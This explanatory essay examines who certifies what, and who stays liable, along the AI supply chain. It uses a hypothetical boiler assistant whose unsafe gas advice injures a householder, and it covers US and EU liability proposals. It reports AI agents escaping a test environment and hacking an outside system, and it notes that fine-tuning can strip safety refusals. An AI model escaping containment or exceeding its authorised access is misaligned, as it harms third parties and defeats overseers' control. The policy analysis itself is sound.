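# Who certifies what, and who stays liable, when an AI model passes from developer to fine-tuner, host and deployer

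## The companies in the chain and the claims they pass on

The AI supply chain is the network of companies that build, adapt, run and sell AI models. First, a developer trains a base model by setting billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to what people type. Training a base model costs so much that few companies do it, so most firms that sell AI products start with another company's model. They may fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples), pay a host to run it, and add instructions, search tools and filters to fit it to one particular job.

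Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, charted these dealings from news articles, press releases and company blogs dating from November 2022 to October 2026. Their filtered map has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links, and many of the organisations hold several roles at once. Some chains are longer than a buyer might guess. In one entry, ByteDance gets OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. The map is densest around the 36 model makers the search started from, and it omits private deals, so it is less reliable for the small firms further down the chain. Cen and colleagues also observe that responsibility fragments when many organisations produce a system together. This leaves open what each company should certify to the next about a model's safety and permitted uses, and who pays when a certified model hurts somebody.

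### A boiler-repair assistant

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A small software company, the application builder, wants an assistant that diagnoses boiler faults. It gathers a few hundred boiler manuals and pays a tuning service to train the model on them. The builder is also the fine-tuner, because it chose to change the model and supplied the data, while the tuning service only ran the job. A host then serves the tuned model in quantized form, storing each weight in perhaps 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the model cheaper to run. The builder adds instructions, a search tool and a filter, and sells the finished assistant to a boiler maker. The boiler maker is the deployer because it offers the assistant to its customers.

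One of them has a boiler that will not light. The assistant guides her through a gas valve adjustment that the manual reserves for qualified engineers. Gas escapes, ignites and burns her.

Most of this already exists. Gas Engineer Software, which sells apps to gas engineers, added an assistant in May 2026 that searches boiler manuals and returns an answer with a citation (*Boiler Manuals & AI Assist Added to the Apps*, 2026). The invented boiler maker gives a similar tool to householders, and that change of audience may matter as much as any change to the weights.

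### What each company can see and change

| Company | Can see | Can change | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its training data, training process and tests | The weights before release; the licence | What others do to the model after download; what users ask |
| Tuning service | The weights it starts from, the manuals, the training run | Training settings; whether to accept the job | The finished product and its users |
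| Application builder | The manuals, its own instructions and filter, its own tests | The tuning data, instructions, tools, filter and choice of host | The developer's training data; exactly how the host runs the model |
| Host | The file it runs; the requests and replies | Numerical precision, serving software, who has access | Why the builder tuned the model; what the boiler maker promised customers |
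| Boiler maker | Its boilers, its customers, their complaints | Who may use the assistant, the warnings, whether to withdraw it | Nearly everything about the model beyond the builder's paperwork |

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a customer-service chatbot with almost the same chain, and argue that each party can typically see and control only the parts it manages. If the model's weights are open, the builder can inspect them, but it may still be unable to inspect the host's software and the other layers around the model. An accident can also happen when no part is broken. In another of their examples, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot about feeling overwhelmed, a database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate classifier flags a crisis, and the employer receives a formal report on a moment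 of stress.

A host may affect how well a model performs, because it chooses the numerical precision at which the model runs. OpenRouter is a service that forwards each request to one of many competing hosts. Its *Provider Routing* page lists the precisions at which hosts serve open-weight models, which range from 4-bit to 32-bit and include "unknown". According to the same page, quantized models may do worse on some prompts. Unless the customer sets a filter, the service chooses a host by price, speed and reliability, regardless of precision. A builder that uses a popular open model this way could therefore serve its customers a model at a different precision from the one it tested.

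The company that runs the tuning service can see more than the host can, but it knows little more about the product. Microsoft's documentation for fine-tuning on its Azure cloud describes an automatic screen that rejects training data with harmful content, followed by an evaluation of the tuned model before the customer can deploy it. Boiler manuals would pass a screen for hate and self-harm, because such a screen doesn't distinguish a page for householders from a page for engineers.

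After the accident, it will be hard to tell whose contribution caused the bad advice. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) explains why. The parts of a model do not stay separate when combined, and the paper compares the result to a blended soup. More formally, different sets of upstream steps can yield a final model with the same behaviour, so the behaviour alone does not reveal which steps took place. If the companies kept a copy from every stage, an investigator could put the customer's question to the original model, the tuned model at full precision and the quantized one, and see where the answer changed. Even then, the fault may appear only when the tuning, the compression and the builder's instructions act together.

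When a developer keeps the weights and sells access only through its own service, it is also the host and the tuning service. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) treats fine-tuning in that setting as joint production, in which the provider supplies the model and computing and the customer supplies data and expertise. The developer keeps powers that nobody has over a downloaded model. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests every fine-tuned model in 13 safety categories and blocks any model that fails too many examples in a category. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company sorts incoming requests by risk and can cut off access for a whole customer, or for a single end user if the customer passes along an identifier. OpenAI can also withdraw a model, normally with at least six months' notice if it is generally available, and customers then lose any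 fine-tuned versions of it.

Even so, this developer would probably have missed the gas valve. The 13 categories include hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but none covers whether a repair instruction is correct, and OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations for their own use. OpenAI is also phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. Under the timetable in its *Deprecations*, even active customers lose the ability to start new jobs on 6 January 2027. A company that wants a model tuned on its own manuals will then need another vendor or an open-weight model. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, notes that bringing the roles into one company may simplify accountability but centralises control and limits what outsiders can see.

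### Four kinds of claim

No company sees the whole chain, so each relies on what the previous one tells it. These statements come in four kinds, which people often confuse.

An identity claim is a claim that a file is a particular model. The developer might publish a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, and the tuning service can recompute it on the copy it downloaded. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, warns that an insider with access to poorly protected storage could alter the weights and compromise many downstream products without detection. A matching hash rules out any such change made after the developer computed the hash. Fine-tuning and quantization both alter the file, so after either step the developer's hash no longer matches, whether or not the change was harmless.

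A provenance claim covers what went into the model, who did the work and what process they used. The tuning service might state that it started from version 2 of the developer's model and trained it only on these 300 manuals. For training data, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends a manifest that records the version and origin of each source, checksums, and every processing step.

A safety claim describes a model's behaviour, for example "in this test, the model refused 97 of 100 requests for instructions on dangerous gas work". That number means little unless the reader also knows which version of the model the tester used, at what numerical precision, with what instructions, and whether the requests resembled those of a householder without heating or those of a saboteur.

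A permission claim is a claim that the recipient may use the model for a given purpose. The developer's licence might forbid uses that endanger life, and the builder's contract might restrict the assistant to registered engineers. Such terms are use limits, and they add to limits in public law that no licence can lift. For example, *Man handed suspended sentence after illegal boiler replacement risks carbon monoxide leak* (2026), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a man who moved a boiler and its flue without gas training or registration. Another engineer found the result "immediately dangerous". HSE noted that gas work without registration is illegal.

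Establishing one kind of claim does not establish another. In the boiler case, every identity and provenance claim could be true, as could the developer's safety claim about the original model, and the customer would still have been burned. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026), on systems that infer what people think or feel, has a rule that also applies here: evidence about a model and validation for a particular use answer different questions, and neither can replace the other.

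### The form a claim takes

The sentence "refused 97 of 100" can reach the boiler maker in several forms, each with different consequences if it is false.

An attestation is a statement that an identified party makes about a specific model or process for others to rely on. If no outside body has checked it, it is a self-attestation. A company can add a digital signature so that readers can detect later tampering, but the signature does not make the statement true.

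A contractual warranty is a promise in a contract that a fact is true. If the fact is false, the buyer can normally claim compensation, up to any cap the contract sets, without proving that the seller was careless. The warranty usually protects only the parties to that contract, so the burned customer cannot claim directly under the host's warranty to the builder.

A third-party certificate records that an outside body examined something against a stated standard. Its worth depends on what the body examined and when. A certificate for the 16-bit version of a model does not cover the 4-bit version unless the certifier chose to include it.

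A model card is a type of document, though people sometimes mistake it for a level of assurance. It describes a model's intended uses, its limitations and often its test results, and developers usually publish it beside the download. Partnership on AI lists model cards among the guidance that developers can give to companies downstream. One card may contain claims about identity, provenance, safety and permission, along with advice and some marketing. Whether any line binds the developer depends on its wording and on what the contract or licence incorporates.

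### The legal ideas

The details differ between countries and between American states, but a handful of ideas recur.

A company is negligent if it has a legal duty to take reasonable care, fails to take it, and causes harm as a result. The customer might argue that the boiler maker should have tested the assistant on gas questions before offering it to householders. A certificate can be used as evidence of whether the boiler maker took reasonable care. Relying on a credible certificate may look careful, but perhaps not if it plainly covered a different model.

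Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for the injury it causes even if the maker took all reasonable care, though the injured person must still prove the defect and the causal link. For AI, the difficult questions are whether a model counts as a product and which of five companies is its maker.

Misrepresentation is a false statement that leads someone to act on it and suffer a loss as a result. If the tuning service lied about what it trained on, the builder may have a claim against it. The customer, who never saw the statement, will struggle to show that she relied on it.

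Indemnity is a promise by one company to cover another's losses from a stated kind of claim. For example, a builder might indemnify a boiler maker against injury claims. The builder would then bear the cost of those claims, but the customer's rights would stay the same. The promise is worth only as much as the company making it can pay, which may not be much if it is a small software company.

Finally, a defendant that has paid can often recover part of the money from another company liable for the same harm, even with no contract between them. Lawyers call this contribution. If a court orders the boiler maker to pay in full, the boiler maker can pursue the builder or the host for their share. To succeed, it has to show what they did wrong, which requires evidence from parts of the chain it could never see.

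### Three views of who should answer

The NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, summarised public comments on this problem in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024). The commenters disagreed along roughly the same lines as people still do.

On one view, the developer should certify the most and stay liable. It makes the critical early decisions, has knowledge that nobody downstream can reconstruct, and can fix a flaw once for every product built on the model. In the boiler case, the developer would be liable for a model that readily gives strangers instructions for gas work.

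A rival view is that duties should pass to whoever changes or deploys the model, because harm depends heavily on context. The Center for Data Innovation, in a comment that NTIA quotes, argues that operators make the most important decisions about an algorithm's effect on society. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how the EU's AI Act already divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers. But the paper also notes that software suppliers have sometimes pushed risk management onto users who lacked the practical control to do it.

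The remaining view is that each company should certify its own work and be liable for it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that no single actor has a complete picture, and that putting the whole burden on one would make it liable for things outside its knowledge and control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of who holds each layer of a system, so that liability for a failure follows control of the layer. Under this proposal, naming one company as the system's owner would not make it responsible for layers it cannot control. This approach is weakest when a failure has causes in more than one layer. If tuning and compression together led a model to give bad advice, each company may have certified its own part truthfully.

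Much of the disagreement depends on factual questions. A developer's certificate is very useful if its refusal test still predicts how the assistant behaves after tuning and quantization. Otherwise, somebody downstream must test again. Having each company sign for its own work helps only if the next company can check what it received, or at least has some chance of catching a lie. A use limit protects the householder only if it is passed on at each handover, all the way to the boiler maker's website. Software companies and drug manufacturers have used attestations and certificates for years, and their record can help show whether people sign such documents carefully or out of habit. A certificate might change who pays the burned customer, or only which company reimburses which afterwards.

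## The view that the developer should certify most and stay liable

People who hold this view usually start by comparing AI to ordinary products. If a defective toy car injures a child, the parents can sue the manufacturer. "Why should AI be treated any differently?" asked Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's announcement of a liability bill he introduced with the Democrat Dick Durbin in 2025. Supporters also argue that liability would give developers a reason to make safer products. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* says that companies rush products to market without adequate safety measures, and argues that clear liability would make developers design responsibly from the start.

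The developer also knows the most about the model, including where it failed in tests before release. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes the developers of base models as "generally well-resourced" and able to reduce risks effectively. A company that modifies another company's model may know only part of how it was made, and can weaken its safeguards without noticing. The builder of the boiler assistant could read every manual in its training set and still not know whether the original model readily guided strangers through gas work.

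Ability to pay also matters, because liability influences a company only up to the amount it can lose. If the builder has £200,000 in the bank, a £5 million claim deters it no more than a £200,000 claim does, and the burned customer collects £200,000 either way. A large developer can pay in full, but not every AI company can. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, lists a bankruptcy filing by the chatbot company Character.ai among the week's news.

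### The cheapest avoider of harm

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, developed the economic argument for this view in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Accidents and their prevention both cost society something, whoever pays, so the law should try to keep the total low. Courts cannot work out the best precaution for every product, but they can hold liable the party best placed to find a worthwhile precaution and take it cheaply, known as the cheapest cost avoider. That party will take the precaution if it costs less than the damages it would otherwise expect to pay.

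Suppose 200 companies build repair assistants on one model, and bad gas advice from each assistant would cause £50,000 of harm a year. The developer could spend £1 million, once, on training the model to withhold gas work from unregistered people. Alternatively, each builder could write and test its own filter for £20,000, or £4 million in total. Assume that either step prevents all the harm. If the builders are liable, each spends £20,000 to avoid £50,000 in damages, which prevents the accidents but costs £3 million more than necessary. If the developer is liable, it spends the £1 million and the builders don't need filters.

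The builders could in principle get the same result by contract, each paying the developer £5,000 for the fix, but each would prefer to wait for the other 199 to pay. If the weights are open, many builders will never have dealt with the developer.

Different numbers can easily change the answer. If only 20 of the products dealt with gas, their filters would cost £400,000, and the builders could avoid the harm more cheaply than the developer. Other companies' changes to the model can also undo the developer's fix, since fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the new training data is harmless. If the fix lasts in only 50 of the 200 products, the other 150 builders need filters anyway, at £3 million. The total is then back to £4 million, plus the cost of finding out which products still have the fix.

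### Rules for developers before rules for fine-tuners

Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, reach a similar position when they ask what governments in the EU and UK should do about "downstream developers", meaning anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another company's model, including by adding tools around it. In the boiler case, that is the application builder. There are many such companies. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from about 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Fine-tuning is also cheap, typically costing less than 1% of what the original training did.

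If a government regulated these companies directly, it could step in when one of them makes a model more dangerous, and well-meaning companies would know what to do. But the regulator would have thousands of very different firms to watch, and compliance costs would burden the small ones most. Some would leave the market and others would ignore the rules. Those that tried to comply might lack the expertise, or the access to the model, to find the risks they had introduced.

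Putting the duty on developers keeps the number of regulated companies small and builds on what several of them already do, such as monitoring customers and restricting fine-tuning. But the regulator may have no power over a fine-tuner that does something dangerous. A developer could exploit this gap by setting up a subsidiary to train a model on data that the parent is not allowed to use. Developers might also protect themselves by banning modifications or storing everyone's chats. Many of the possible duties are impractical for open models.

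A government could also publish voluntary guidance or clarify how negligence law applies, without passing new regulation. This is easy to start and doesn't restrict innovation. But small firms may ignore the guidance, courts develop the law slowly, and an injured person will struggle to prove carelessness when the companies hold the evidence.

Williams and colleagues want voluntary guidance at the very least. They expect rules on developers to be necessary too, because safeguards do little good if a later company can remove them cheaply and the developer hasn't planned for that. Rules on fine-tuners would come later, if modified models turn out to cause enough harm. They would apply only to fine-tuners who change an already regulated model and either knowingly alter its safeguards in a significant way or have other reason to think the change created an unacceptable risk. The rules would probably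 never apply to a firm training a model on boiler manuals. Fine-tuners who are covered would register, then show either that the risk remains acceptable or that they have dealt with it.

The article makes a stronger case for extensive certification by developers than for holding them liable for all harm. It is mostly about regulation, though on negligence it notes that a fine-tuner's risks may be easier to foresee when the modification is for a particular field. It also concedes that verifiable examples of harm from modified models are "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because the causal link is hard to prove.

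### What the developer would certify

On this view, the developer would certify much more than a file's identity and a test score from release day. Williams and colleagues propose guidance that covers much of the rest: clear version records, a list of prohibited modifications, information about which other changes are likely to raise the risk, and tests that a fine-tuner can run on the modified model. They also want the developer's risk assessment to consider what others might do to the model.

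The demanding part is testing the model after foreseeable changes by customers. Before release, a developer could fine-tune copies on data like its customers' own, such as repair manuals and customer-service transcripts, and compress each copy to 8 and 4 bits. It would repeat the gas-work test on every version and publish the worst score as well as the best. If the original refused 97 of 100 dangerous requests and the worst copy refused 81, the boiler builder would know not to rely on the 97. The certificate would also state its limits, perhaps at most 10,000 training examples and no fewer than 4 bits, and anyone who went beyond them would have to test again.

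A developer can leave a margin too. Williams and colleagues mention "buffers" in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. If 80 refusals were the lowest acceptable score, the developer might hold back the release until the original model reached 95. None of these tests would show whether the finished assistant reads a boiler manual correctly, so the builder would still have to check that.

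A government could require developers to produce such evidence. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators discussed letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

### The American debate of autumn 2026

Liability became a national issue in the United States after AI companies disclosed that their agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into outside computer systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which runs a large public repository of models.

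The Trump administration rejected new safety rules but welcomed lawsuits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused to give AI companies a government liability shield (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). On 9 October a new White House task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, or face unspecified consequences.

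Existing law may be too weak for this. The main federal hacking statute requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to hack anyone. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department cybercrime official, would not expect a charge under the present statute. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted in the same article, thinks a company can claim ignorance only the first time. Civil claims are also difficult. Eastland found few precedents on how careful a developer has to be or who pays when an agent goes wrong.

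Hawley proposed to fill the gap. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, he called AI agents a product and said that "the people who made it" should answer for reckless design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). By the next day, he and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The bill sets separate tests for operators and developers, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). An operator would be liable, in civil and criminal law, if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable measures against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

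The bill covers only hacking, so it would not help the burned customer. The incidents behind it are also unusually simple, because OpenAI both built and ran the agents, and there was no fine-tuner or deployer to share the blame. The CLAIM Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, looks more relevant to long chains. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

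Some people would go further and make developers strictly liable. Kahn compares this to the law on keeping a tiger, under which owners in many places must pay for any injuries the tiger causes, whatever precautions they took. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged Congress at the September hearing to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Strict liability would spare victims from having to prove, using the developer's own records, what a careful developer would have done. It would also give developers a reason to look for precautions that no court would think to demand, because they would be certain to pay for any harm.

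Kahn objects that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The last is a serious worry for small builders, because a developer that must pay for accidents in other people's products may prefer to make the products itself. Builders who expect the developer to pay may also take less care, unless they remain liable for their own mistakes. Several Republican senators at the hearing worried about falling behind China. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, supports liability but objects to using it as an argument against regulation. Damages are paid only after the harm, and no developer could pay them for a large enough disaster.

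### How the AI LEAD Act would split liability

The Durbin–Hawley bill, the US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), is the most detailed American proposal for dividing liability. It defines "developer" more broadly than usual, as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. In the boiler case, both the base model's developer and the application builder would probably count as developers. A "deployer" is anyone who uses or operates the system, which includes the boiler maker and perhaps the host.

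An injured person could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express warranty, or selling a product with an unreasonably dangerous defect. Only the last claim is one of strict liability. For a design claim, the injured person would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. A court could infer a defect from the circumstances if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause.

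A deployer would answer as if it were a developer if it intentionally misused the system or made a "substantial modification". That means a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and that alters the system's purpose, function or design. A developer that sells fine-tuning or publishes weights for people to adapt would have trouble calling ordinary fine-tuning unanticipated. If the boiler accident happened in the United States, the main outcomes would be these:

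| Situation | Who answers under the bill |
|---|---|
| The system was defective; a solvent developer is before the court; the boiler maker neither modified nor misused it | The developer. The court must dismiss the boiler maker if it asks |
| The system was defective, but the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach | Potentially the boiler maker, as fully as the developer would have. It can then try to recover the money from the developer |
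| The boiler maker made a substantial modification that caused the harm | The boiler maker, as if it were a developer |
| Developer and boiler maker both contributed | Each for the portion its own conduct caused |

The bill does not say how two developers should share damages, although the split between the base model's developer and the application's developer is often disputed. It would void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, so a developer could not avoid liability just by disclaiming it.

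Its warranty rule could apply to certificates, because an express warranty includes any "material, positive statement" about the product. A customer would not need a contract with the developer to sue for strict liability, and the warranty provision does not mention one either. She might therefore have a case over the claim that a model refused 97 of 100 dangerous requests if the product fell short of it and she was hurt as a result. That would make certificates more meaningful, but it would also give developers a reason to certify as little as possible. Lawmakers who want both liability and informative certificates would probably have to make some certificates compulsory.

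The bill has made little progress since its introduction on 29 September 2025. BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* shows it in committee from that day and records no later step, and PolicyRisk also lists it as introduced. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg has questioned the fairness of applying the bill to new lawsuits over harm that occurred before it became law, a concern that would also apply to any successor bill.

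### Uses that nobody foresaw

A developer cannot foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model. Williams and colleagues accept this and doubt that developers could predict the risks of every modification.

Defenders of developer liability can reply that the developer need only foresee kinds of use. It may never have heard of this boiler, but it can expect householders to ask for help with dangerous repairs. The AI LEAD Act takes roughly this approach. Its strict liability claim covers products that are dangerous in reasonably foreseeable use or misuse, and its claim for missing warnings requires that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it.

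The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, uses the same objection to argue for strict liability for developing the most advanced general-purpose systems. It reasons that if nobody can anticipate a risk, reasonable care cannot remove it, and a law based on carelessness leaves the victim with nothing. This is a good argument for compensation but a weaker one for prevention, because a developer can't guard against a danger it hasn't imagined, though it might search harder or release more slowly. The institute would also leave systems built for a particular field under that field's own legal standards. Much of the boiler case would therefore still depend on gas safety law, and the builder had the manual's warning in its training data.

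### Whether open weights would survive

Liability is harder to manage for developers that publish weights, because they earn nothing from a free download and cannot recall it, whereas a developer that sells access can raise its price to cover claims, watch for misuse and withdraw a dangerous model. Open-weight developers might stop publishing if they faced unlimited claims, much as some vaccine makers left their market over liability in the 1980s. According to 葉, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they say widen defensive capabilities and increase transparency.

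Supporters of liability can answer that the developer chose to give up those controls. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that Congress consider strict liability for harm from the malicious use of openly released weights, because access to the weights makes it easier to remove safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's narrower version of strict liability would cover only the most advanced systems, which would exempt most releases. The AI LEAD Act would excuse a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a substantial modification.

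That excuse might not help the developer of a powerful open model much, because it can anticipate that somebody will strip out the safeguards, and under the bill an anticipated change is not a substantial modification. If the developer is abroad and ignores American courts, the deployer may have to pay in its place. A boiler maker might then refuse a free model unless a solvent host offered an indemnity with it. Companies could still use open models on those terms, but would lose some of the savings that attracted them.

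## The view that duties should pass to whoever changes or deploys the model

In the boiler case, the developer made none of the decisions that came just before the accident. The application builder put engineers' pages into the training data, and the boiler maker offered the result to householders. Critics of developer liability conclude that duties should move down the chain along with the decisions. Some want a company that alters a model to be responsible for the alteration, and others want a company that deploys a model to be responsible for the use it chose. These can be different companies, as in the boiler case, where the builder changed the model and the boiler maker chose its use.

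### Answering for a change

A fine-tuner knows what it trained the model on and why. It can also easily measure the effect by running the same test before and after training. Suppose the original model refused 97 of 100 requests about dangerous gases and the tuned model refuses 81. The fine-tuner could have found out in an afternoon that its training had reduced refusals by 16. The developer may not know that the tuned model exists, in which case it could not test it.

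The rule also improves incentives, since a fine-tuner that expects the developer to pay has little reason to run the test. A garage that fits new brakes to a car is responsible for them, and few people would want the carmaker to pay if they fail. The case for the rule is slightly weaker with AI models, because fine-tuning can change weights throughout the model, whereas a mechanic can take the brakes off and inspect them. Testing the model before and after fine-tuning helps only with behaviour that somebody thought to test.

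### Answering for a use

A model can be safe in one job and dangerous in another with the same weights. A registered engineer can make good use of the advice that led to the householder's burns, and the boiler maker decides which of them gets it.

The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, argued in its comment to NTIA that regulators should concentrate on operators, meaning whoever deploys an algorithm, rather than on developers. NTIA agreed that some risks only appear after deployment and that a deployer may use a system in ways its developer never intended. But it concluded that developers and deployers share responsibility. It said developers should tell deployers what a system is for, and deployers should report back on how they changed it and what happened.

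Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has taken a similar line on AI agents. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) reports that, in non-binding remarks at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he objected to the idea that agents "break loose" and act on a will of their own. He considers an agent a tool, and he said that when a tool does what somebody told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that some companies had described systems acting beyond human control, but that later reviews of the audit trails showed the systems following instructions. He did not exempt developers, since Reuters understood him to mean developers who instruct agents, and he suggested that the FTC's power over companies that hide data breaches could also cover AI developers.

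Two years earlier, Ferguson had defended a developer on related grounds. He dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson warned that punishing a developer because other people could misuse a multipurpose tool would stretch the agency's authority and chill innovation. The FTC has since set the order aside. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the agency explained that the complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive material itself, that the product was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr knew or had reason to know that users would break the law with it. A developer that had received many complaints about gas advice would find it hard to claim that it had no reason to know.

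Ferguson's principle is easiest to apply when somebody told the agent to do the harmful thing. It is harder to apply to the boiler maker, which told the assistant only to help customers with faults. Whoever gives a tool a broad instruction could be held responsible for everything the tool does in carrying it out, or the tool could be considered defective. Hennis divides the responsibility between the two parties. The developer answers for the design, the defects and the limits it declared, and the deployer answers for the tasks it set, the access it granted and the supervision it arranged.

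That split, like the warranty rule in the AI LEAD Act, gives a developer a reason to declare as little as possible. The RISE Act, another US Senate bill, would counter this by protecting developers from some lawsuits if they disclose enough.

### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the fullest attempt to turn both ideas into law. It sets duties and backs them with fines, but compensation for injured people falls mainly under the EU's Product Liability Directive and national law.

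The Act treats a model and a system built on it as separate things, each with its own "provider". A provider is a company that develops the model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. If the boiler case happened in Ireland, the developer would be the provider of the model. The provider of the assistant would be either the builder or the boiler maker, depending on whose name the product carried. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a system under its own authority, such as a boiler maker that runs the builder's branded assistant on its website. Duties can therefore apply to the model and the system at the same time, as the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* points out. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) sorts the companies into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, with no separate category for hosts.

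Article 53 covers what the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, must tell the companies that build on it. Annex XII lists the minimum contents. In its published answers on the rules, the European Commission groups them as follows:

- the tasks the model is meant for and its acceptable use policy
- its architecture, number of parameters, and input and output formats
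- the instructions, tools and infrastructure needed to integrate it
- the type and origin of the data used for training and testing, and how the developer selected it

These documents would give the builder many claims about identity, provenance and permission, but few about safety. The developer must record its test results in a separate file that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask to see. The builder is entitled to enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, but Annex XII does not mention test scores. The builder could therefore learn that the model has 70 billion parameters without learning that it refused 97 of 100 dangerous requests.

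Open-source developers owe neither set of documents if the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without payment, and if the weights, architecture and usage information are public. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations falls into this group. The builder in the boiler case downloaded a free model, so it may have no right to any documentation.

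A developer can also clearly exclude the EU from the places where it offers its model. If a builder puts the model into a product there anyway, the Commission treats the builder as the model's provider. A builder such as a small software firm would then have to document training it had no part in.

### The one-third rule

The Act does not specify when a fine-tuner becomes the provider of a new model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a fine-tuner becomes one only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is the modification's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used), with a threshold of one third of the compute used to train the original model.

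Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, that comes to

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

and a third of it is 2.1 × 10²⁴. The builder's 300 manuals might contain 10 million tokens. Training on them once takes

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations,

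which is 500,000 times below the threshold. To reach it, the builder would need about 150 million manuals.

Developers do not always publish their training compute. If a fine-tuner cannot find out or estimate the figure, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10²⁵ (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model.

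| For the 70-billion-parameter model | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Fallback threshold, if the original compute is unknown | 79 billion | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Training on the boiler manuals | 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |

Oddly, under the fallback, a company that trains this model on 100 billion tokens becomes a provider if it cannot work out how much compute the original took, but not if it can. Anyone planning a run of that size should first ask the developer for the compute figure.

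According to the European Commission, a fine-tuner that crosses the threshold has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the new data. It must also appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model has it too, so the fine-tuner must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

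The Commission decides case by case who modified a model, and control of the weights may be an important factor. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service and the developer keeps the weights, the developer may count as the modifier even though the customer supplied all the data.

### Small changes with large effects

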